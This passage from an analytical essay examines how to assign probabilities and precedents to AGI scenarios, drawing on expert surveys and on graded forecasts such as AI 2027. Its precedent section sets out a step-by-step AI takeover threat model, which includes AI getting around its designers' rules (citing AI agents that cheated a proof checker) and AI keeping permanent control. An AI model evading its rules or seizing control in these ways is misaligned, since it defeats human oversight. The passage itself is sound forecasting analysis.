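If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by a certain date, and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 5 percent. This assumes that only AGI can cause the catastrophe. If weaker AI has a 2 percent chance of causing it when AGI does not arrive, that adds 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, for a total of 6 percent.

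Two people can agree on the 5 percent but arrive at it from different estimates. A second person might give AGI only a 10 percent chance of arriving but expect it to cause a catastrophe half the time, which also makes 5 percent. While AGI remains hypothetical, the two might support the same spending on prevention. Once someone builds it, the first person's estimate rises to 10 percent and the second's to 50 percent. Scenarios that begin with AGI concern only these higher estimates, so a reader who compares them with a survey about AI in general may see a disagreement that doesn't exist.

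Dates need the same care. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert put even odds on 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the overall chances:

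| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The last column is approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate questions. Overall, the panel's answers imply a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, which reaches 50 percent only some years later, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would still be a poor summary.

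The panel's definition was also demanding. It required an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Brockman's "we're there" does not necessarily contradict a median of 2050 if he meant a less demanding definition.

### Long chains of steps

A scenario is usually a chain of events, and the probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a scenario has ten steps, each 90 percent likely given the earlier ones, its probability is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. A reader could therefore accept every step as very likely and still think the scenario probably won't happen.

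Small disagreements about the steps compound in the same way. The catastrophe Barrett and Baum describe happens only if six conditions all hold. If each condition is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the catastrophe is 53 percent likely. At 80 percent each, it is 26 percent likely, and at 50 percent each, less than 2 percent.

A scenario's estimated probability can depend heavily on whether each step is judged given the earlier ones. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, criticised a detailed story in which AI takes over the world. Marcus supposed that the story needed eight unlikely developments, gave each a 5 percent chance and, for simplicity, treated them as independent. The result was about 4 in 100 billion, which Marcus called "indistinguishable from zero".

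But such steps are not independent. A company that had built an excellent AI researcher would be far more likely to build a better one. If the first step had a 5 percent chance and each of the other seven had a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the story would have a probability of about 0.4 percent, which is still low but about a hundred million times Marcus's figure. Marcus rightly pointed out that one delay would push back every later step. That makes the story's dates improbable, but it doesn't rule out the ending, because the delayed steps could still happen.

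A more careful calculation comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. By "transformative" they mean AI that does nearly all valuable work for no more than a human costs, including physical work, and that firms use on a large scale. They broke this into ten conditions:

| Condition | Probability given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
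| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI does not itself cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

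The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying so many probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. They say the method could mislead if an analyst overlooked other routes to the same outcome, or forgot to raise the later probabilities to fit a world where the earlier steps had succeeded. They believe they avoided both mistakes. For example, they assumed that in a world close to AGI, chip factories would be built much faster than they are today, but war and heavy regulation would also be more likely.

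The table is useful mainly because readers can change one number at a time. Someone impressed by progress since 2023 might raise the first three probabilities to 95, 95 and 80 percent. With the other seven unchanged, the product would be about 7.5 percent, nearly 19 times higher. The two sides would then know that they disagreed mostly about algorithms and running costs.

The sudden takeover in Barrett and Baum's model is one route to losing control of AI, and growing dependence on many interlocking AI systems is another. If there were three independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance, the probability that at least one led to a loss of control would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. An author who presents the probability of one route as the probability of losing control will therefore give too low a figure.

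### Why detail convinces

Adding details can't make a story more probable, but readers often find a detailed story more believable, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983. In their best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most then judged it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The first can't be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

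Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. One group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although relations could also break down without an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

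The story of the accountants and the levy shows how this could happen with AGI. Suppose that, given AGI, a government has a 20 percent chance of taxing computing power. If it does, two large firms have a 30 percent chance of moving abroad, and if they move, neighbouring countries have a 40 percent chance of agreeing on a common rate. The full story has a probability of 2.4 percent, compared with 20 percent for the tax alone, but it sounds more like something that would really happen.

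Kahn's case for including such details still holds, but authors can guard against the side effect by first estimating the probability of the broad event ("some government taxes AI computing by 2035") and then telling the story.

### Three scenarios do not deserve a third each

People who have no idea how likely several outcomes are often treat them as equally likely, as the climate modellers did in 2001. The probability they give each outcome then depends on how they divide up the future.

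Allyn-Feuer and Sanders show this with a 20-sided die that is weighted in an unknown way. Someone who counts two outcomes, a 20 or something else, would put the chance of rolling a 20 at 50 percent, while someone who counts the faces would put it at 5 percent. Counting faces is sensible for a die, but the future has no equivalent set of outcomes to count. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 22 ways the years to 2043 could go, from a severe pandemic to a superintelligence that warns people to shut it down. Transformative AGI arrives in only two of them, which gives a "neutral" guess of 2/22, or 9 percent. They point out that a list with 20 AGI futures and two others would have given 91 percent.

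The eight futures built earlier from control, shared benefits and institutions have the same problem. Uncontrolled AI does serious damage in two of them, Containment and Breakdown, so if all eight get equal weight, the probability of serious damage is one in four. If a team struck out Guided comfort and Containment as contradictory, six futures would remain and the probability would be one in six. If it chose only Steady plenty, Orderly inequality and Breakdown, the probability would be one in three, even though nothing about AI had changed.

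Three scenarios are convenient to present, but their number is not evidence that the catastrophic one has a 33 percent probability. An author who publishes three scenarios without probabilities should at least say that they are not equally likely.

A single story also covers very little of the future, so the chance that events will match Breakdown in every detail is close to zero. Assigning probabilities to a set of scenarios makes sense only if each scenario represents a group of futures, the groups don't overlap, and together they include everything that could happen under the shared premise. An author can arrange this by asking which scenario the world will resemble most, although a future that only loosely resembles a scenario then counts toward it as much as one that matches it closely.

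### Imagining futures can inflate the numbers

Scenario exercises can make people's probability estimates worse. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people, including specialists, about the futures of Canada and Japan, including whether Quebec would leave Canada. The possible answers were mutually exclusive and covered every case, so their probabilities should have added up to 1. After participants worked through scenarios of how the different futures could come about, their probabilities added up to more than 1.

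Suppose an expert begins with 60 percent for a pragmatic future, 30 percent for an optimistic one and 10 percent for a catastrophe. The expert spends an afternoon working through how the catastrophe could unfold and raises its probability to 30 percent, then spends another on the optimistic future and raises that probability to 40 percent. Having found no reason to doubt the pragmatic future, the expert leaves it at 60 percent, so the three probabilities now add up to 130 percent.

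In Tetlock's experiments, scenario exercises led experts to give competing outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory, were the most susceptible. They are also the people a scenario planner would most want to invite. The exercise may still help them consider futures they had ignored, but whoever runs it should collect probabilities for all the scenarios at once and have the participants reconcile them.

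In a large survey on AI and the economy, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*) checked whether each person's scenario probabilities added up to 1 and asked people with inconsistent answers to revise them. They also compared forecasts for particular scenarios with the same person's overall forecast. The corrections made little difference to the combined results. Probabilities that add up to 1 can still be badly wrong.

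Expert forecasts over long periods have a mixed record. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about risks over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where expertise gave no short-run advantage. An AI specialist may therefore deserve extra trust about next year's models but not about governments in 2050.

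### What 272 experts said about catastrophe

The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows how much a probability estimate depends on the question. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Between rounds, they read one another's anonymous reasons and could change their answers.

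They did this both for business as usual and for the pragmatic, cost-effective steps. These are four of the average probabilities of catastrophic harm:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

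Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five remained above 10 percent.

The same people answered for both scenarios, so the gap between the columns isn't due to comparing gloomy experts with cheerful ones. But the researchers described the pragmatic measures in only one sentence, because they feared that more detail would steer the answers. One expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another a powerful regulator, so a government can't treat the drop from 21.5 to 12 percent as the effect of any particular policy.

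The word "catastrophic" also covered far more than it does in most AGI scenarios. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy. Earlier forecasting tournaments set a much higher bar, such as 800 million deaths, and their participants gave probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. Reading the 21.5 percent as the chance of human extinction would be a very large mistake.

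The people differed too. The study's experts specialised in the risks of AI, and some had volunteered. The researchers acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than successful forecasters do.

Because the risks overlap, their combined probability is also unknown. For dangerous capabilities and weapons, each at 12 percent under pragmatic measures, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 12 percent, if the two always happened together, to 24 percent, if they never did. With all 24 risks, the possible range is much wider. The study did not collect estimates of this combined probability. Its estimates also did not assume AGI, so they do not give the probability of catastrophe once AGI exists.

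### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Karger and colleagues attached probabilities to three scenarios of AI's abilities by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. A task counts only if AI does it as cheaply and reliably as people do.

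The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants about eight hours on average. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public. Average probabilities for three of the groups were:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
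| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The groups gave similar answers overall, but people within them disagreed widely. Among AI experts, the middle half of the answers for the slow scenario ranged from 16.5 to 60 percent.

Karger and colleagues then asked what would happen to the economy in each case. If progress was rapid, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5 percent overall. The median low and high estimates for rapid progress were 1 and 7 percent. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different views of how AI progress would affect it, rather than how fast AI would progress.

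The experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about when AGI would arrive. A set of scenarios that takes AGI as given therefore still has to explore the larger disagreement.

### A survey question that went wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel had considered similar scenarios before. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert predicted that by 2030, 23 percent of panelists would say the world was closest to the rapid scenario and 28 percent would say the slow one. That leaves 49 percent for the moderate one.

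The question behind the 23 percent figure asked for a share of people, not the probability of rapid progress, as the blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The Institute's own report had originally read the figure as a probability. The two numbers can differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, and thinks that 90 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid and 10 percent would choose it by mistake if it was not. The expert should then expect an average share of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, or 26 percent.

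The Institute corrected the wording but defended the question, because people in 2030 may dispute whether progress was rapid, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. That is a sensible aim, but at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. Nobody knows how many others did, so the 23 percent is weak evidence about what the experts believe. titotal suggests asking people directly for their own probability and adding a separate question that researchers can score.

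*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario was extremely aggressive, with household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected much less still had to choose "slow" as the closest match, so the 28 percent covers slow progress and everything slower. The objection now looks stronger for robots than for software. The Government Office for Science cites a February 2026 measurement in which leading models completed software tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time.

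A single average from the panel, such as 23 percent, also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed or how uncertain each one was. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that each of these accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts.

The numbers can also go out of date quickly. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The announcement made the estimate obsolete, though it doesn't show that 60 percent was wrong, since likely events sometimes happen early.

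### The most likely year and the median year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the story that Marcus criticised. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds ever better AI systems that speed up AI research, and superhuman AI follows in 2027. In one ending the developers slow down, and in the other they race ahead and AI replaces humanity. The two endings don't imply even odds, because the team wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same starting point.

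Many readers took the title as the date when the team expected AGI. In November 2025 the team added a note to explain that 2027 had been its most likely single year at the time of publication, and that its median forecasts were somewhat later. Invented numbers show how both can be true:

| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Probability by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
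| 2028 | 12% | 32% |
| 2029 | 9% | 41% |
| 2030 | 7% | 48% |
| 2031 | 6% | 54% |
| Later or never | 46% | |

AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but the chance that it arrives by the end of 2027 is only 20 percent. The median year is 2031, the first by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived. The median is later than the most likely year because AGI can't come much earlier than 2027 but could come decades later.

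A scenario has to be set in some year, and the most likely one is a reasonable choice. But budgeting as if AGI were certain to arrive that year would be a mistake. Planning for the median year, 2031 in this example, can also go wrong, because a government that isn't ready until then has roughly even odds of being too late. If being unprepared would be disastrous, the government might care most about the first year with a 20 percent chance, which is 2027.

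The team's estimates have also changed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Their later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still. The scenario's title stayed the same throughout, so readers have to look elsewhere for the team's forecast.

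### A number, a range or neither

A single probability is defensible when the outcome is precise, has a date and can be checked later. "Fewer than 59 percent of American adults are in the labour force in 2030" meets this standard. The scenario "Regulated Progress" does not, nor does any other scenario whose label depends on what its author values. The author should also state the premise, who gave the number and why. Without reasons, critics have no argument to correct, as with the figures from Makridakis and Michailidis.

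A range is better than a single figure when informed people have considered the same question and still disagree. The economists' average for rapid progress was 14 percent, but the middle half of their answers ran from 7 to 20 percent. For catastrophe given AGI, the range might have to run from below 1 percent to above 50. Even a range that wide is worth publishing, because it shows readers that they shouldn't trust anyone's exact figure. How much precision readers need depends on the decision they face.

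An author can reasonably leave out probabilities when a scenario is a complete story, when scenarios overlap, or when officials will use the set only to find weaknesses in a policy. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would change it. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how the forecast would differ under another investment or diplomatic strategy.

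METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small trial of conditional questions with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. For one question, they estimated the probability that AI progress would more than triple in speed if, by 2027, AI had matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks. The answer would help a government decide in advance how to react to such a test result. A team with an optimistic, a pragmatic and a catastrophic scenario could do the same, leaving the three stories without numbers and estimating a probability range for a few events that separate them, such as whether people can still switch off the most capable AI five years after AGI arrives.

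## Precedent: has anything like it happened?

A precedent is a past case similar enough to a scenario, or to one of its steps, to count as evidence about it. Someone who doubts a story about AGI may want to know whether anything like it has happened before, and whether earlier stories written in the same way turned out to be informative. The answers can differ, for example when a forecaster with a good record describes something entirely new.

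### Choosing what to compare

One way to use the past is to take a group of similar cases, called a reference class, and count how many ended in a certain way. That share is a first estimate of how likely the new case is to end the same way. Insurers can do this for young drivers because they have millions of drivers to count. The other way is analogy, a detailed comparison with one or two past cases. Scenario writers mostly rely on analogy because only a handful of technologies have changed every industry.

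Both methods depend heavily on the choice of cases. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and the two disagreed about this choice. Kokotajlo complained that economists dismiss growth above 10 percent a year as unprecedented. He argued that the growth rate itself has risen over the long run, so a further rise would continue the pattern. Collier answered that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution.

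If farming and industry were the only two great economic transitions in 10,000 years, or about 400 generations, a generation picked at random has a 1 in 200 chance of seeing one begin. That figure doesn't apply to a generation that already has steam engines pumping water out of its mines, because that generation wasn't picked at random. A better reference class would be generations in which machines had just begun to do a kind of work that only people could do before, but that class is too small to give a reliable frequency.

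Kokotajlo also mentioned rabbits and grass, which reproduce in weeks, as proof that physical things can multiply quickly. They show that no law of nature forbids very fast growth, but industrial growth, unlike theirs, can depend on planning permission and advanced chips. Individual countries have grown by more than 10 percent a year, as China did for several years in the 2000s, mostly by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

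### Broad gains after a painful transition

The Industrial Revolution in Britain is the usual precedent for an optimistic future with a difficult start. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Wages then caught up, and more than doubled by 1900. Some workers, such as handloom weavers, never recovered. Britain had over 200,000 of them in the 1820s, and their pay fell by more than half as power looms spread. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, but did not effectively limit children's hours in textile mills until 1833.

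A country can therefore grow richer for two generations before most of its workers benefit much. An optimistic scenario that describes prosperity in 2045 should also explain how people live in 2035.

Wages are less likely to recover after AGI, because AGI could do most of the new jobs too, as in Korinek's model. Horses provide a harsher precedent. *The Forthcoming AGI Revolution* cites the economist Jean-Baptiste Say, who argued in 1828 that machines could never replace horses in busy cities. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the early twentieth century and about 3 million by 1960. Unlike horses, people can own shares and vote for pensions, so their prospects would depend much more on ownership and politics than on whether anyone still needed their labour.

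### Slow adoption

Electricity took decades to raise productivity in American factories because owners at first just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. The big savings came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and use cheaper single-storey buildings. Many owners waited to do this until their old factories wore out. Computers were similarly slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

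This is good evidence for a pragmatic scenario in which AGI works well for years before firms reorganise around it. The main reason for doubt is that AGI, unlike an electric motor, could help plan the reorganisation. It also runs on equipment most offices already have. The Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million by late 2025.

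Those figures show fast adoption but not fast reorganisation. A firm whose staff use ChatGPT to draft emails is still much like the factory that attached an electric motor to its old shafts.

### Nuclear weapons and catastrophic risk

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They concluded that it could not, and the test went ahead without the public knowing about the calculations. The United States and the Soviet Union later built tens of thousands of warheads, although each side knew that a nuclear war might destroy it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

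These events make several steps of a catastrophic AGI scenario easier to believe. Governments have accepted a risk of enormous disaster to avoid falling behind a rival, and experts have judged in secret whether an experiment endangered everyone. A safety system has also failed, leaving the outcome to one person.

Nuclear weapons are a poor match for AI. A bomb cannot copy itself or resist people who want to dismantle it. Its key ingredients are hard to make, while a trained AI model is a file that a thief could copy. Companies also have a commercial reason to spread AI widely, which they don't have for bombs. No war between nuclear powers has led to a large exchange of warheads, so the nuclear age is a precedent for living with a catastrophic risk but can't show how often such a risk ends in catastrophe.

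### Has anyone held back?

Pragmatic and optimistic scenarios often depend on people restraining themselves. In 1974 prominent biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of this work could resume under safety measures matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

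Asilomar shows that researchers can pause promising work because of a danger nobody has yet observed. But the field was small, few companies had money at stake, and public agencies that paid for much of the research could cut off anyone who ignored the rules. AI developers depend on investors who want a return. The organisers also set aside deliberate misuse, such as biological weapons, which AGI scenarios need to cover.

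The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with rivalry between states. It came into force in 1970 and allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons, while the other members agreed to forgo them in return for help with civilian nuclear power. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and North Korea signed and then left. The treaty was also not the only reason other countries held back, since many of them had American protection.

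Makridakis and Michailidis want a global AGI Safety Council modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors could probably find the huge data centres used to train the most advanced AI. They would have much more trouble finding a copied model, or telling from outside whether a data centre was being used to design medicines or cyberweapons.

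The timing may also differ. The treaty came more than twenty years after the first bomb, and left the countries that already had bombs ahead of everyone else. If a lead in AGI lasts and lets one country dominate the rest, a treaty signed after AGI is built may be too late. The two precedents make restraint plausible but give little reason to assume it will happen without money, inspections or a powerful sponsor.

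### What if there is no precedent?

None of these cases involves anything more intelligent than people, so they lack the most important feature of superintelligence. Humans came to dominate other large animals partly through intelligence, but those animals did not design humans or choose what humans would want.

The lack of a precedent for human extinction is hard to interpret, because nobody could look back on one. If 1,000 inhabited planets each faced a 10 percent chance of extinction every century, about 349 would still have inhabitants after ten centuries, and historians on every one of them would find an unbroken record of survival. If the risk were 1 percent, about 904 planets would survive, and their historians would find the same record. Some philosophers reply that survivors should still lean towards the lower risk, because safer worlds contain more survivors, but even on this view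 a long record of survival proves less than it seems to.

Survivors can learn more from false alarms like Petrov's and from the extinction of other species. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, climate and interbreeding contributed, so even this case doesn't clearly show a more capable species eliminating a less capable one.

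Writers who want to use precedent anyway can split a scenario into steps and look for a past case of each. The step in which AI speeds up AI research now has some direct evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. For a sudden takeover, the comparison might look like this:

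| Step | Nearest precedent | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Developers race despite the danger | The nuclear arms race | Whether they would stop if the danger became obvious |
| AI speeds up AI research | METR's estimate for Anthropic | Whether this continues until AI far exceeds people |
| AI gets around its designers' rules | The AI agents that cheated a proof checker | Whether AI would do so when much more was at stake |
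| A small force defeats a much larger one | Francisco Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor in 1532 | Whether AI could do it without an army |
| AI keeps control of the world permanently | None | Whether it is possible at all |

Pizarro had fewer than 200 men, but civil war and disease had already weakened the Inca empire, and the later conquest depended on local allies. Anyone who cites this as a precedent should therefore say who the AI's allies would be.

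Suppose the evidence suggests a 20 percent chance that the first four steps all happen. If the probability of the last step could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the probability of the whole takeover is between 0 and 20 percent. Precedent sets an upper limit for this route, but only arguments about how superintelligence would work can narrow the range. The precedents also come from different centuries and different kinds of conflict. No past case contains all the steps in order, so the link between each step and the next has to be argued for separately.

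A slow loss of control has better precedents. Many countries already depend on electricity grids and payment systems that nobody could switch off for long without great harm. These systems have no goals of their own, but they are a precedent for the step in which people become too dependent to turn back.

Looking for precedents is just as useful for testing optimistic scenarios. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. The campaign is a strong precedent for eliminating one disease with an effective vaccine, but not for curing most diseases within a decade.

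### How Makridakis's forecasts turned out

In *The Forthcoming AGI Revolution*, Makridakis and Michailidis review Makridakis's earlier forecasts of technological revolutions. They credit his 1995 article with predicting telework, online shopping and global connectivity, but it missed the explosive growth of the internet, smartphones and the influence of social media. His 2017 article correctly predicted that AI would automate mental work, but underestimated language models and neglected public resistance to automation and the rivalry between states.

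Makridakis and Michailidis don't calculate a success rate, which would be hard to do because they count "global connectivity" as a success and the growth of the internet as a failure, although these were largely the same development. Broad forecasts are also easier to get right but less useful to a business deciding what to build. The review is more useful for seeing what kind of mistakes the forecasts made. In both articles, Makridakis got the general direction right but expected slower progress than occurred and failed to foresee much of the social reaction.

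### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It tells a story for each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims from the first three years:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
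| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The evaluation's bottom row gives totals of 8 and 6 for the last two columns, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) The technical claims were more accurate than those about society, and Kokotajlo tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do.

The evaluator spent about an hour grading the predictions, mostly by intuition, and other graders can disagree. For example, the evaluator listed the claim that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among the most impressive predictions, but Collier listed it among those that did not come true, because some developers did train bigger models.

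The story's best predictions are still impressive. Kokotajlo wrote that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering. He expected useful AI assistants in 2026. He told Collier that he had just kept asking what the obvious next step was, and had been lucky with some of the exact years.

He also expected new chip factories to relieve the chip shortage in 2024, and AI propaganda to divide the internet until political camps used separate technology. Neither happened. Kokotajlo admits he was probably wrong about propaganda but is unsure how wrong, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. Some events came sooner than in the story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and that AI beat people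 at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025.

Kokotajlo got 19 of 35 claims right, or 54 percent. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts and counts 33 hits (48 percent), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The two rates are weak evidence of who forecasts better. Kokotajlo was looking up to three years ahead, which is harder. On the other hand, his evaluator had to decide which sentences counted as predictions, and included one as easy to satisfy as "the hype is building".

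Readers also return to the 2021 story because its predictions have held up well. The best of fifty such stories would look impressive even if all fifty writers had been guessing, so Kokotajlo's record deserves somewhat less weight than it would if someone had picked his story in advance for grading.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains more numbers, so it is easier to check. An early outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that events were about one month behind the scenario by the end of September 2025, but noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

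The scenario's own team followed with AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction the team calculated a pace, where 100 percent means that reality kept up with the story and 50 percent that it moved half as fast. The overall result was about 65 percent. Some of the individual predictions were:

| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
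| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading developer's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65 percent depends on several choices. The team averaged by category. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent, and taking their median 84 percent, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would have dominated the result. For the length of coding task that AI can complete, the pace was either 104 or 66 percent, because the team had originally published a graph with an error. The score for how much AI speeds up software research was especially low. According to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, this was mostly because the team had revised its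 estimate of the starting level, not because the speed-up had grown slowly.

The team also judged most of the story's descriptions to be on track, but conceded that some were easy to get right. For example, the account of how developers train models to follow a written set of rules was already true when the story came out.

In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent. The team had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the failed SWE-bench one, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress had sped up. In the story, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority by mid-2026, but the team saw no sign of this. The story was closer on China's technical position. It had the best Chinese models about six months behind, and they were actually about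 four months behind.

Three months later, Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate to mean that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. On that measure, the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. In nine months, the same team had found progress a third slower than in the scenario on one set of measures and well ahead of it on another.

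Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches the opposite conclusion from data on everyday work inside OpenAI and Google. AI was 80 percent reliable only on tasks that would take a person up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. Naam calculates that *AI 2027* overstated the length of real research tasks AI could handle by a factor of more than 100. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

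These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because AI could speed up a laboratory a great deal by doing thousands of short tasks even if it often fails at long ones. Real tasks are also often vague, and Naam had to estimate how many failures were due to poor instructions or faulty tools. But the later chapters of *AI 2027* require AI that can replace researchers entirely, so weak performance on long, messy tasks would be strong evidence against its dates. METR's estimate addresses the pace of research more directly, but it covers only one company and ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Together, these findings are reason to distrust any single percentage that sums up the scenario's record.

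### The British scenarios after three years

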